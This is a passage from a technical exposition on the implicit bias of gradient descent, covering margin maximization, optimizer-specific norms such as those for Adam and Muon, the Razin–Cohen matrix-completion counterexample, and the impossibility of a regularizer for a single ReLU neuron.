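But the matrix equals ‖β‖^(1/2) times the inverse Hessian of F(β) = (2/3)‖β‖^(3/2). The factor ‖β‖^(1/2) is a single positive number at each moment, so it changes how fast β moves along its path without changing the path. In the proof for mirror flow, the accumulated gradient remains a combination of the inputs when each contribution has a positive weight, so the rest of the argument still holds. For an underdetermined linear problem, training from β₀ therefore ends at the zero-loss solution that minimizes

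(2/3)‖β‖^(3/2) − β₀·β/√‖β₀‖,

provided that β₀ has a lower loss than β = 0. Other researchers had already found the time-warped form and derived its regularizer for squared loss, assuming that training converges. Vega and colleagues proved convergence and extended the result to other convex losses.

In the example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the two-layer network starting from the coefficients (1, 0) ends at about (2.31, 1.35), while ordinary gradient flow ends at (1.8, 1.6). Weight normalization, which trains the length and direction of the coefficient vector separately, ends at about (1.24, 1.88) if the vector that stores the direction starts with length 1. Vega and colleagues cover weight normalization with another time-warped potential. As the two-layer network's starting point shrinks to zero, its solution approaches the one with the least Euclidean norm, (1, 2), though more slowly than under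 ordinary gradient flow.

This result gives an explicit regularizer where the standard method had failed, but only for a network whose product is a vector. It does not cover matrix completion, which requires the product to be a matrix.

### Classification and the margin

In classification, the usual losses never reach zero. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the exponential loss of a linear model is Σexp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ). Once the model classifies every example correctly, this loss keeps falling as w grows, and the logistic loss behaves similarly. Since w grows without limit, theorists study its direction w/‖w‖, which determines how the model classifies new inputs.

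The margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. Maximizing the margin is equivalent to the problem

minimize ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear model can separate the two classes, gradient descent with a small enough constant step converges to the direction of maximum Euclidean margin. So a norm can again describe the result, with a margin constraint in place of the requirement of zero loss.

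The main reason is that the exponential loss gives each example a weight of exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) in the gradient. If yᵢ w·xᵢ is 10 for one example and 12 for another, the first has about 7 times the weight of the second. Once w is ten times longer, the ratio is about 500 million. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary contribute, and a direction built from those examples alone satisfies the optimality condition for the maximum margin.

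Unlike in regression, the starting point doesn't affect this limit. But *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) recounts that the length of w grows only like ln t after t steps, with a correction on the order of ln ln t. The direction can therefore take a very long time to settle.

### What survives in deeper networks

For homogeneous linear and ReLU networks, Lyu and Li, with a later addition by Ji and Telgarsky, proved a weaker result. Once gradient flow has reached a low enough loss to classify every example correctly, its parameters converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

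minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where f(θ; x) is the network's output. A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions: θ is a combination, with nonnegative coefficients, of the vectors yᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ) for examples that meet their constraint exactly. For a linear model these conditions guarantee the minimum. For a network the problem is not convex, and they are comparable to finding that a slope is zero without knowing whether the point is a minimum.

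Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, examined when the stationary point is actually an optimum.

| Network | What gradient flow is guaranteed to reach |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Global optimum |
| Diagonal linear, two layers | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| The same, if no hidden unit's weights vanish in the limit | Global optimum |
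| Fully connected ReLU, two layers | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| The same, if every hidden unit has a nonzero input on every example | Local optimum, not necessarily global |

Training can miss the optimum even in a small ReLU network. Let the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼) both have the label +1, and let the network have two hidden units with positive output weights. The first unit's input weights start pointing straight up, so it is active on both examples. The second unit's input weights start pointing straight down, so it is inactive on both and receives no gradient. Training therefore enlarges only the first unit, which needs a sum of squared weights of 8 to give both examples an output of 1 on its own. Two units, each active on one example, would need only about 3.9 in total.

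The failure can also occur from a random starting point. Vardi and colleagues proved that, for a suitable dataset, a two-layer ReLU network initialized this way has a positive probability of converging to a stationary point that is not a local optimum. The resulting network satisfies a necessary condition for minimizing the norm of the weights, but minimizing the norm would give a different network.

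The loss can also change which function is minimized. For classification, minimizing the weight norm under the margin constraint in a diagonal network with k layers is equivalent to minimizing the (2/k)-quasi-norm of its coefficients, (Σ|wᵢ|^(2/k))^(k/2). This describes the trained network only if training reaches the global optimum, which the results in the table do not guarantee. With squared loss and a very small initialization, training the same architecture minimizes the ℓ1 norm at every depth of two or more.

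*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) extended the stationary-point result from gradient flow to mirror flow on the weights. Because the weights grow without limit, which margin applies depends only on the potential's shape far from zero. For a potential like Q, that shape is the ℓ1 norm for any α. Two potentials can therefore lead to the same margin problem, but mirror flow may take exponentially longer to approach a solution with one than with the other.

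### How the optimizer changes the norm

Gradient descent is one of the steepest descent methods. Each method takes the step that reduces the loss fastest among steps of a given size, and the methods differ in the norm that measures size. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute entry) gives sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight matrix, the spectral norm (the largest singular value) gives a step that sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1. Muon, an optimizer used to train large language models, averages recent gradients and then approximates this step.

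For linear classifiers, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that steepest descent with respect to a norm maximizes the margin measured in that norm. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves corresponding results for more than two classes, including one for Muon with exact singular values.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this work to networks with smooth activations, such as the squared ReLU. They found that gradient descent with momentum favors the Euclidean margin. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, and Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, both favor the ℓ∞ margin. For Muon, the relevant norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. As with gradient flow, the proofs guarantee only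 a stationary point of the margin-maximization problem. They also require a decaying step size and assume that the direction of the parameters converges with a positive margin.

Small details of an optimizer can overturn these results. Adam normally adds a small constant to its denominator to prevent division by zero, but Gronich and Vardi left it out. An earlier analysis that kept the constant but omitted Adam's momentum found a bias towards the Euclidean margin. As the gradients vanish, the constant eventually dominates the denominator, and the method behaves like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi justify omitting the constant on the grounds that it is typically negligible throughout real training.

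Wu and colleagues found the same problem in Muon. In practice, Muon divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant, by default 10⁻⁷, and then applies a polynomial five times to bring the singular values near 1. When the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the result of the division is tiny, and the polynomial roughly multiplies it by a fixed number, so the update is nearly proportional to the gradient. For linear classification with small enough steps, they proved that this version of Muon converges to the Frobenius margin, like gradient descent, instead of the spectral margin.

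Their simplest example has one input matrix, diag(2, 1), with label +1. The maximum-margin solution is proportional to diag(2, 1) for the Frobenius norm and to the identity matrix for the spectral norm, so the ratio of the first diagonal weight to the second is 2 for the Frobenius norm and 1 for the spectral norm. In runs of 500,000 updates with a positive constant, the ratio moved towards 2, and did so earlier when the constant was larger. With the constant set to zero and five applications of Muon's usual polynomial, the ratio lies between 5/9 and 3/4, so neither norm describes the result.

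The theorem describes the limit of infinite training time, which may be far from practical conditions. The five applications multiply singular values near zero by about 485, so with the default constant, the update is close to proportional to the gradient only once the gradient's norm is well below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Until then, Muon may behave much more like its idealized version. Wu and colleagues leave open whether large networks show the change late in training.

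These optimizer-specific norms describe the result in classification but not in regression. Gunasekar and colleagues argued that the mirror flow theorem can have no counterpart for steepest descent on regression problems, except with the Euclidean norm. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) notes that the same limitation applies to reparameterized models. For sign descent, the mirror flow proof fails at its first step because taking the signs of the gradient's entries can produce a vector outside the span of the inputs. With the single input (1, 2) and output 5, sign descent from zero moves along (1, 1) and ends at about (1.67, 1.67). This is the solution with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, but sign descent does not find that solution in general when there are several examples.

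## How can gradient descent drive every norm to infinity?

None of these proofs covers matrix completion in general. One natural guess was that gradient descent minimizes a different norm for each depth of matrix factorization. With two factors it would minimize the nuclear norm, and with more factors it would minimize Schatten-p quasi-norms with smaller p, which are closer to the rank. Experiments by Arora and colleagues seemed to fit this guess. When they trained on a small number of entries from 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10, three or four factors recovered the missing entries much more accurately than two.

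### The conjecture that no norm is enough

Gunasekar and colleagues had proved the nuclear norm conjecture for two factors and commuting measurements. Arora and colleagues extended the proof to any number of factors. The result was still the solution with the least nuclear norm, so their theory did not support the guess.

They also constructed problems of this kind in which the result does not minimize any Schatten-p quasi-norm with p below 1. In the smallest, training ends at the 3-by-3 matrix diag(1, 1, 0). Changing the second entry of the first row and the first entry of the second row to 0.5 gives another solution, with singular values 1.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. The nuclear norm is still 2, but the Schatten-½ quasi-norm falls from 4 to about 3.73, so training did not minimize it.

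The theory therefore suggested only the nuclear norm, whatever the depth. But a single norm could not explain why extra factors improved recovery, and when data were scarce, neither shallow nor deep factorizations minimized the nuclear norm. These results led Arora and colleagues to their conjecture. As Razin and Cohen state it, for every depth of at least two and every norm or quasi-norm, there is a set of known entries for which gradient descent with small steps and a start near zero is not guaranteed to find a solution with the smallest norm.

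### A matrix with one missing entry

Razin and Cohen based their proof on a 2-by-2 matrix with first row (x, 1) and second row (1, 0). The training data are the two ones and the zero, and x is missing. Every value of x fits the data. The singular values of the completed matrix are

½(√(x² + 4) + |x|) and ½(√(x² + 4) − |x|).

Their product is always 1, so one shrinks as the other grows.

| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
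|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimizing any norm keeps x within a bounded range. To see this, write the completed matrix as xE + P, where E has a single 1 in the upper-left corner and P contains the two known ones. The triangle inequality gives

‖xE + P‖ ≥ |x|‖E‖ − ‖P‖,

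which grows without limit as x moves away from zero. For a quasi-norm, the first term on the right is divided by a constant, but the conclusion is the same. The range depends on the norm. For every Schatten norm and quasi-norm, the minimum is at exactly x = 0.

Effective rank is highest at x = 0 and falls towards 1 as |x| grows. No completion has rank 1, because the determinant is always −1 and a 2-by-2 matrix of rank 1 has determinant 0. But the distance to the nearest rank-1 matrix equals the smaller singular value, which tends to zero as |x| grows. Lowering the effective rank as far as possible therefore requires sending |x| to infinity, whereas minimizing a norm keeps x bounded.

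### Why the missing entry diverges

During training, the product matrix does not yet fit the data. Let its rows be (x, b) and (c, d). The loss is

ℓ = ½[(b − 1)² + (c − 1)² + d²],

so training moves b and c towards 1 and d towards 0. The loss does not depend on x directly, but x still changes because it shares its factors with the other entries.

The proof follows the determinant, xd − bc, from a positive starting value. Razin and Cohen assume gradient flow from a balanced start, where each pair of neighboring factors satisfies Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ. Under these conditions, each singular value of the product matrix changes at a rate that depends on its own size (a later section gives the equation), and a positive singular value never reaches zero. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so the determinant never reaches zero. Since it changes continuously,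 it stays positive.

Because the determinant stays positive, xd > bc throughout training. Once b and c are close to 1, xd must exceed roughly 1, so the size of x must exceed roughly 1/|d|. For example, x is above about 10 when d has fallen to 0.1, and above about 100 when d has fallen to 0.01. Fitting the known zero exactly would require d = 0, which is impossible while the determinant is positive. Training can therefore only approach a perfect fit, and x diverges as it does.

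With two factors and a product matrix that starts at α times the identity, one can check this directly. The matrix stays symmetric, so b = c, and the entries follow the equations

dx/dt = 2b(1 − b),

dd/dt = 2b(1 − b) − 2d²,

db/dt = x(1 − b) + d(1 − 2b).

Combining the equations shows that the determinant, xd − b², changes at a rate of −2d times its current value. It therefore shrinks by an exponential factor but never becomes zero. Since b stays between 0 and 1, the first equation implies that x never decreases.

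The divergence is slow. Late in training, d is close to 1/x and 1 − b is close to 1/x², so x grows at a rate of about 2/x². This makes x roughly proportional to the cube root of the training time, so increasing x tenfold takes about a thousand times as much training time.

### Bounds in terms of the loss

The theorem of Razin and Cohen turns this argument into bounds that hold at every moment of training, for any depth of at least two. If the determinant starts positive, then for every norm or quasi-norm

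‖W‖ ≥ a/√ℓ − b,

where W is the product matrix, and a and b are now positive constants that depend only on the norm. At the same time,

effective rank of W ≤ 1 + 10√ℓ,

with the constant 10 slightly rounded, and the distance from W to the nearest rank-1 matrix is at most 3√2·√ℓ.

The first bound follows from the size of x. Each of the three errors on the known entries is at most √(2ℓ), so when ℓ is below ½, the condition xd > bc gives

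|x| > (1 − √(2ℓ))²/√(2ℓ).

The triangle inequality then converts this into a bound on the norm. For the nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms, a = 1/√2 and b = 8, which gives the following values.

| Loss | x is beyond | Each of these norms is at least | Effective rank is at most | Distance to rank 1 is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 68 | 62 | 1.10 | 0.042 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 705 | 699 | 1.01 | 0.0042 |
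| 10⁻⁸ | 7,069 | 7,063 | 1.001 | 0.00042 |

If the loss tends to zero, every norm and quasi-norm tends to infinity while the effective rank tends to 1. The conjecture was only that each norm would end above its minimum on some dataset, which could be different for each norm.

### Experiments with two, three and four factors

To test whether ordinary gradient descent behaves the same way, Razin and Cohen trained factorizations with two, three and four factors on this problem. They drew random starting weights, redrawing them if the determinant was negative. For each depth, they repeated the run with smaller steps and smaller starting weights until further reductions made no noticeable difference. Each run stopped when the loss fell below 10⁻⁴ or after five million steps.

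The size of x increased as the loss fell. At each depth, all the runs first followed the same curve, then left it at different points, after which x grew less. Runs with more factors, a balanced start, smaller steps or smaller starting weights stayed on the curve longer. The largest difference was between two factors and three.

This is weaker than the theorem's prediction. A NeurIPS reviewer of Razin and Cohen's paper noted that x seemed to settle at a finite value in all the two-factor runs and some of the deeper ones. The reviewer also doubted that a loss of 10⁻⁴ was low enough to count as a perfect fit. At that loss, the theorem only requires x to exceed about 68, so runs that stop there can show growth but not divergence. The reviewer later thanked Razin and Cohen for plots of longer runs.

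The leveling off happens partly because real gradient descent takes finite steps, which generally upset the balance between the factors immediately. The determinant can then cross zero, and once it is negative, x no longer has to diverge. Razin and Cohen proved that a small imbalance δ delays this crossing. Their bounds hold for a certain time, or until the norms have reached a certain level. As δ shrinks, the guaranteed level rises like a power of ln(1/δ) for two factors, but like a power of 1/δ for three or more. This agrees with the longer growth in deeper factorizations, but for three factors the power is only 3/320, too small to explain the size of the difference in the experiments.

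### A positive determinant and a known zero

The theorem applies only when the determinant starts positive. Razin and Cohen showed that the probability of a positive start is one half if the starting entries are independent and each has a continuous distribution symmetric about zero. Reversing the signs in the first row leaves the matrix's distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of its determinant, so the two signs are equally likely. The probability is also one half for a product of random factors.

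When the determinant starts negative, it can move to −1, and nothing forces x to diverge. Starting closer to zero does not help when the determinant is positive, because multiplying the starting matrix by a small positive number does not change the determinant's sign. So, contrary to the conjecture, a small start cannot guarantee a solution of least norm.

A more serious objection is that the matrix diverges. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Razin and Cohen called such an example "practically less interesting" and pointed out that it did not disprove the nuclear norm conjecture, which applies only when training converges to a solution. Razin and Cohen acknowledge that their result does not formally refute the conjecture. The definition of an explicit regularizer given earlier also applies only when training converges to a solution. In the original problem, the loss tends to zero but the product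 matrix never converges, so strictly speaking the problem does not rule out any R.

A second theorem answers most of this objection. Let the two known ones be any nonzero numbers z and z′, and let the known zero be any number ε. If the determinant starts with the same sign as zz′, then

‖W‖ ≥ a|zz′|/(|ε| + √(2ℓ)) − b,

again with constants a and b, though b now also depends on the known entries. When ε = 0, the norms still diverge for any nonzero z and z′. When ε is not zero, the bound stays finite as the loss tends to zero. The missing entry can also be in any of the four positions, with the condition on the sign adjusted.

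Suppose the known entries are 1, 1 and 0.01. The determinant of a solution is then 0.01x − 1, so x must be at least 100 if the determinant has not become negative. This makes the nuclear norm greater than 100, whereas the solution with x = 0.01 has a nuclear norm of 2. No entry has to diverge in this case, but training that reaches zero loss still ends with a nuclear norm far above the minimum.

The finite version is weaker in that a single dataset no longer rules out every norm. Consider the norm equal to the largest of |x|/1000, |b|, |c| and |d|, where b, c and d are the other matrix entries. With 0.01 as the known lower-right entry, this norm is 1 for every solution with x between −1000 and 1000, so x = 100 is one of its minimizers. Ruling out this norm requires a smaller entry, such as 0.0001, which forces x to be at least 10,000. The conjecture requires only that some small enough entry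 exist for each norm, and one does.

Unbounded growth also occurs in other problems. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) report in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* that gradient descent on matrix factorizations still favors approximately low-rank matrices when the factors keep growing, although many theories assume that the factors stay bounded.

### Symmetric matrices

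The second reviewer also asked whether the example would work for the symmetric factorization X = UUᵀ, for which Gunasekar and colleagues had stated their conjecture. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so its determinant cannot be negative. If the known entries are 1, 1 and 0, no solution exists. If they are 1, 1 and 0.01, every solution has x ≥ 100, and x = 100 gives both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm. The example therefore does not distinguish minimizing rank from minimizing nuclear norm in the symmetric case.

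This also means that the 2-by-2 example does not rule out describing gradient descent on the factorization W = W₂W₁ by a norm combined with a constraint. The definition given earlier lets R depend on the starting point, so R could be the nuclear norm for matrices whose determinant is zero or has the same sign as at the start of training, and infinity for all others. If training on the entries 1, 1 and 0.01 ended at x = 100, it would minimize this R. The theorem still holds because this R is not a norm. The counterexample to the nuclear norm conjecture in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* is therefore a separate and necessary result.

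### Does the loss reach zero?

The bounds imply divergence only if the loss tends to zero. Razin and Cohen proved this convergence in just one case, where there are two factors and the product matrix starts at α times the identity, with α between 0 and 1. The determinant then starts at α², which is positive, so divergence is certain.

The proof uses the three equations above. The loss falls at a rate of at least ½α(1 − b)⁴. Since the loss starts at a finite value and cannot become negative, the total of (1 − b)⁴ over training must be finite, so b must approach 1. The equation for d then implies that d approaches 0.

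For other depths and starting points, only experiments support convergence to zero loss. The same is true of the finite counterexamples, because the proof covers only the original entries 1, 1 and 0. If training got stuck at a positive loss, the result would not show which zero-loss solution gradient descent selects. But the bounds do not assume convergence, and they rule out a close fit with a small norm when the determinant starts positive and the lower-right entry is close enough to zero.

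### From a 2-by-2 matrix to larger networks

The construction extends to larger matrices. For a d-by-d matrix, Razin and Cohen keep the 2-by-2 problem in the upper-left corner, put ones on the rest of the diagonal and set every other known entry to zero. Every solution still has determinant −1, so the same argument applies when the determinant starts positive. In runs with three factors on larger matrices, x again grew as the loss fell. However, the constants in the bounds can depend on the size of the matrix, which led one reviewer to lower the paper's score. These matrices also have only one missing entry, whereas in practical matrix completion most entries are missing.

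Experiments on less artificial matrices also give evidence that the nuclear norm can fail to describe the result of training when nothing diverges. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, trained two-factor models from small random weights on 3-by-3 matrices. One had the rows (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?) and (6, ?, 5). Over 100 repetitions, training reached a particular solution of rank 2, which is the lowest possible rank, but this solution did not have the smallest nuclear norm. When they removed the 6, training reached the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. These experiments test only the nuclear norm, so they do not replace the theorem, but they make it harder to attribute the failure to a known entry being zero.

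The remaining objection is that the network is linear. Two reviewers criticized Razin and Cohen for drawing conclusions about deep learning from a model without activation functions such as ReLU. One linear counterexample is enough to refute the hope that every architecture has its own norm. It cannot show that nonlinear networks have no such norm, so a ReLU network needs a different argument. Razin and Cohen did test one kind of nonlinear network, built from tensors, but those experiments measured its tendency towards low rank and did not rule out norms.

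## Why does a single ReLU neuron have no regularizer?

Vardi and Shamir gave such an argument for a single ReLU neuron, for which any explicit regularizer must be constant away from zero. In their examples, each run converges to a finite zero-loss solution, so the definition of an explicit regularizer applies without modification.

A neuron computes σ(w·x), where x is the input, w contains the weights and σ is a fixed function called the activation. For ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is active on an example if w·x is positive and inactive if it is negative. With the square loss ½Σ(σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ)², gradient flow follows

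dw/dt = −Σ(σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) σ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where σ′ is the slope of the activation. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so examples on which the neuron is inactive do not move the weights.

### Activations that always increase

If σ is strictly increasing, the theorem for linear regression still holds. Because σ takes each value at most once, only one value of w·xᵢ fits the target yᵢ. The zero-loss solutions are therefore the solutions of a set of linear equations, and the difference between any two is perpendicular to every input. Each update is still a combination of the inputs, so by Pythagoras' theorem, if gradient flow converges to a zero-loss solution, it converges to the one nearest the starting point. This covers leaky ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and a small multiple of z, such as 0.01z, when z is negative.

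The first step of this proof fails for ReLU. ReLU outputs 0 for every z ≤ 0, so any w with w·x ≤ 0 fits a target of 0. Two solutions can therefore differ in a direction that is not perpendicular to x.

### A dataset with three examples

Vardi and Shamir used a family of datasets that differ only in a number g ≥ 0.

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, g, g) | 0 |

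The first two examples require w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. If the third weight is s, then w·x for the third example is g(s − 1), and ReLU turns this into 0 whenever s ≤ 1. So for g > 0, the zero-loss solutions are the points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 1. For g = 0, the third input is zero, so s can be any number. The shortest solution for every g is (5, −1, 0), with length √26 ≈ 5.10.

Training starts at w = 0. The first two examples initially push the weights in the direction

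16(3, −1, 0) + 18(4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0),

so w₂ rises at first, even though it must end at −1. This makes g(w₂ + w₃) positive, and the neuron's output on the third example is then above the target of 0. The third example responds by pushing w₂ and w₃ down equally. No other example affects w₃, so w₃ becomes negative. Later, the first two examples pull w₂ down. Once w₂ + w₃ reaches 0, the neuron becomes inactive on the third example and stays inactive. The first two examples continue to move w₁ and w₂ towards 5 and −1, but w₃ is frozen.

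| g | Time when the third example switches off | Weights at that time | Final weights | Length above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never has an effect | – | (5, −1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.170 | (4.70, 0.04, −0.04) | (5, −1, −0.04) | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.138 | (4.61, 0.11, −0.11) | (5, −1, −0.11) | 0.024% |
| 5 | 0.086 | (4.20, 0.21, −0.21) | (5, −1, −0.21) | 0.084% |

The shortest solution is a combination of the first two inputs. For g = 5, the final weights also include about −0.04 times the third input, left over from when the neuron was active on it. As g grows without limit, s approaches about −0.23, and the solution is only about 0.1% longer than the shortest one.

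The datasets for g = 1, 2 and 5 have exactly the same zero-loss solutions, but training ends at a different point for each. Any rule that predicts the endpoint using only the set of zero-loss solutions, such as minimizing a fixed function R, must give the same answer for all three datasets, so it must be wrong for at least two of them.

### From one tie to a constant function

The points (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −0.21) each fit both the g = 0 and g = 5 datasets. Training ends at the first point on one dataset and at the second on the other, so by the tie test R must be equal at the two points. This rules out the Euclidean norm. Every point (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 also fits both datasets, so R cannot be lower at any of them than at these two.

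Two changes to the data spread this tie to other weights. If we rotate all the inputs around the origin in the same way, their inner products do not change, and neither does the starting point, w = 0. The whole path of the weights therefore rotates with the inputs. If we multiply all the targets by a positive number, the weights at every moment are multiplied by the same number. Since the step from (5, −1, 0) to (5, −1, −0.21) is perpendicular to the first vector and about 4.1% as long, it follows that

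R(w) = R(w + v)

for every nonzero w and every v that is perpendicular to w and 4.1% as long. In addition, R(w + βv) is at least R(w) for every β ≥ 0.

If two weight vectors have the same length and the angle between them is at most about 4.7 degrees, a perpendicular step of the required length from either one can reach the same third point, and R is the same at all three points. Any two vectors of the same length are at most 180 degrees apart, so a chain of at most 39 such pairs connects them. R can therefore depend only on the length of w.

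Finally, R does not depend on length. The vector w + v is longer than w by a factor of √(1 + 0.041²), or about 1.0008, so R must be the same at length r, at 1.0008r, at 1.0008²r and so on. About 830 of these steps double the length. The inequality for R(w + βv) also means that R never decreases as the length increases. At a length between two steps, R therefore lies between its values at those steps. Those values are equal, so R is constant.

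The proof does not assume that R is continuous. It also works however small the original tie is, because a smaller tie only requires a longer chain. So solutions within 0.1% of the minimum norm can still rule out every nonconstant R.

Zero is an exception because training stays at w = 0 if all the targets are 0, so R may be lower there than elsewhere. The theorem also holds for neurons with more than three weights, since one can pad the inputs with zeros.

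### Balancedness in a network with one hidden neuron

Vardi and Shamir also studied the network v·max(0, w·x), in which the output weight v is trained along with w. Its regularizer does not have to be constant, because gradient flow preserves a relationship between the two layers.

To derive it, let eᵢ = v·σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on example i. Gradient flow gives

dw/dt = −v Σeᵢ σ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ and dv/dt = −Σeᵢ σ(w·xᵢ).

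Take the inner product of the first equation with w, and multiply the second by v. Since ReLU satisfies σ′(z)z = σ(z), both right-hand sides become −v Σeᵢ σ(w·xᵢ). Therefore

d/dt(‖w‖² − v²) = 0.

Enlarging w and shrinking v by the same factor does not change the network's output, so the loss is flat in that direction and gradient flow never moves along it.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves the general result for networks of any depth with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. At each hidden neuron, the squared length of the incoming weights minus the squared length of the outgoing weights stays constant during gradient flow. This holds for every dataset and every differentiable loss. If all the weights start small, this difference stays small, which keeps the layers balanced. When two consecutive layers have no activation between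 them, a stronger matrix version holds, and Razin and Cohen assumed this kind of balance in their proof.

In the network with one hidden neuron, Vardi and Shamir start w at zero and v at a small positive ε. (If both started at zero, neither would move.) Then v² = ‖w‖² + ε² throughout training, so as ε tends to zero, training can end only where v = ‖w‖. We could capture this constraint by setting R to |v − ‖w‖|, which is zero everywhere training can end in this limit.

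R might also distinguish between balanced parameters. Each balanced pair corresponds to a single vector u = vw, and the network computes max(0, u·x), just like the single neuron. If the three-example datasets produce another tie, rotations and rescalings extend it to all balanced parameters except zero, so R must be constant on them. Balancedness would then be the only bias that a function of the parameters could express, and it does not favor any of the functions that the network can compute with a positive v.

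This second theorem depends on an assumption that Vardi and Shamir did not prove. They assume that for every small enough ε, gradient flow reaches zero loss on the datasets with g = 0 and g = 5, and that for g = 5, the third coordinate of u approaches a negative limit as ε tends to zero. They tested this in simulation with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and six values of ε between 1 and 10⁻⁵. All the runs reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁵, and the third coordinate appeared to settle at a negative value. The assumption is plausible because the third example switches on and off here too.

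### What this implies for wider networks

Vardi and Shamir argue that their results also limit regularizers for wider networks. If a single formula described the bias of two-layer ReLU networks of every width, it would have to work for networks with one hidden neuron, where it could express only balancedness. So the formula could not be a general preference for small norms or for few nonzero weights. This argument does not rule out an R that applies only to networks with, say, 100 hidden neurons. Ruling that out would require ties between the parameters of such networks.

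In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) developed an algebraic method for counting the quantities that gradient flow conserves for every dataset. In the linear and ReLU networks they examined, they found none that were independent of the known balancedness laws. They describe such laws as a "weak" form of implicit bias because the laws determine which properties of the starting point survive training. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) showed that shallow ReLU networks have no further laws and extended the analysis to building blocks of modern architectures, including attention layers.

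These results agree with the theorem on one hidden neuron but cannot replace it, because the absence of further conservation laws does not show that no informative R exists. For example, linear regression has no quantity that is conserved for every dataset, because some dataset can push the weights in any given direction, but it still has an explicit regularizer.

### A small slope on the inactive side

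Vardi and Shamir's impossibility result for ReLU no longer holds if the activation has even a slight positive slope for negative inputs. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) covers the network with one hidden neuron and a leaky ReLU activation of any positive slope. If training starts with v and w nonzero and v² at least ‖w‖², and gradient flow reaches zero loss, then its endpoint satisfies the KKT conditions for minimizing an explicit function of the product vw among zero-loss solutions. For a balanced start, this function is a constant multiple of the one given earlier for two-layer linear networks, which is built from the 3/2 power of the norm.

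The difference between the two activations may be hard to see in practice. For a single leaky neuron with a slope of 0.01 on the three-example dataset with g = 5, only (5, −1, 1) now fits exactly, because the third example requires w₂ + w₃ = 0. But when w₂ + w₃ is negative, the slope reduces both the error on that example and its effect on the weights, so the example's gradient is 10,000 times smaller than it would be on the active side. The weights first approach (5, −1, −0.21), much as they would with ReLU. The third weight then takes hundreds of units of time to climb to 1, although the switch-off happened before time 0.1. The regularizer for leaky ReLU describes the weights at the end of this climb, so it can poorly predict the result of a run that stops earlier.

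### Starting at exactly zero

ReLU has a corner at z = 0, so one has to choose its slope there. Vardi and Shamir choose 1, but their theorem holds for any positive value. If the slope were 0, as in the analysis by Lai and colleagues, a neuron that started at w = 0 would never move. It could reach zero loss only if every target were 0, and almost any R with its minimum at w = 0 would satisfy the definition.

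w₃ freezes regardless of this choice. From a tiny start such as 0.001 × (6, 1, 0), the neuron is active on all three examples, and the path is almost the same. But the proof requires starting at zero, the only point that every rotation leaves in place. From any other fixed starting point, rotating the data no longer rotates the whole path. Since R may depend on the starting point, a tie in one direction then doesn't directly imply a tie in any other.

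*Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) avoids both choices by using smooth activations and nonzero starts. One of its models computes a/(1 + e^(−wx)), with both parameters trained from (w, a) = (0.922, 2.868). The first dataset is a single example with input 1 and output 1, and the second is a single example with input 12.307 and output 1.400. The zero-loss solutions of each dataset form a curve, and the two curves cross at about (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40). Gradient flow reaches the first crossing point on the first dataset and the second crossing point on the second dataset, so R must be equal at the two points. The activation is strictly increasing, but the earlier theorem does not apply because a is also trained.

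One tie leaves many possible regularizers, so Zhang and colleagues designed activations that produce more ties. They showed that one can construct an activation, as smooth as desired, for which any continuously differentiable R that depends only on the displacement from the starting point must be constant.

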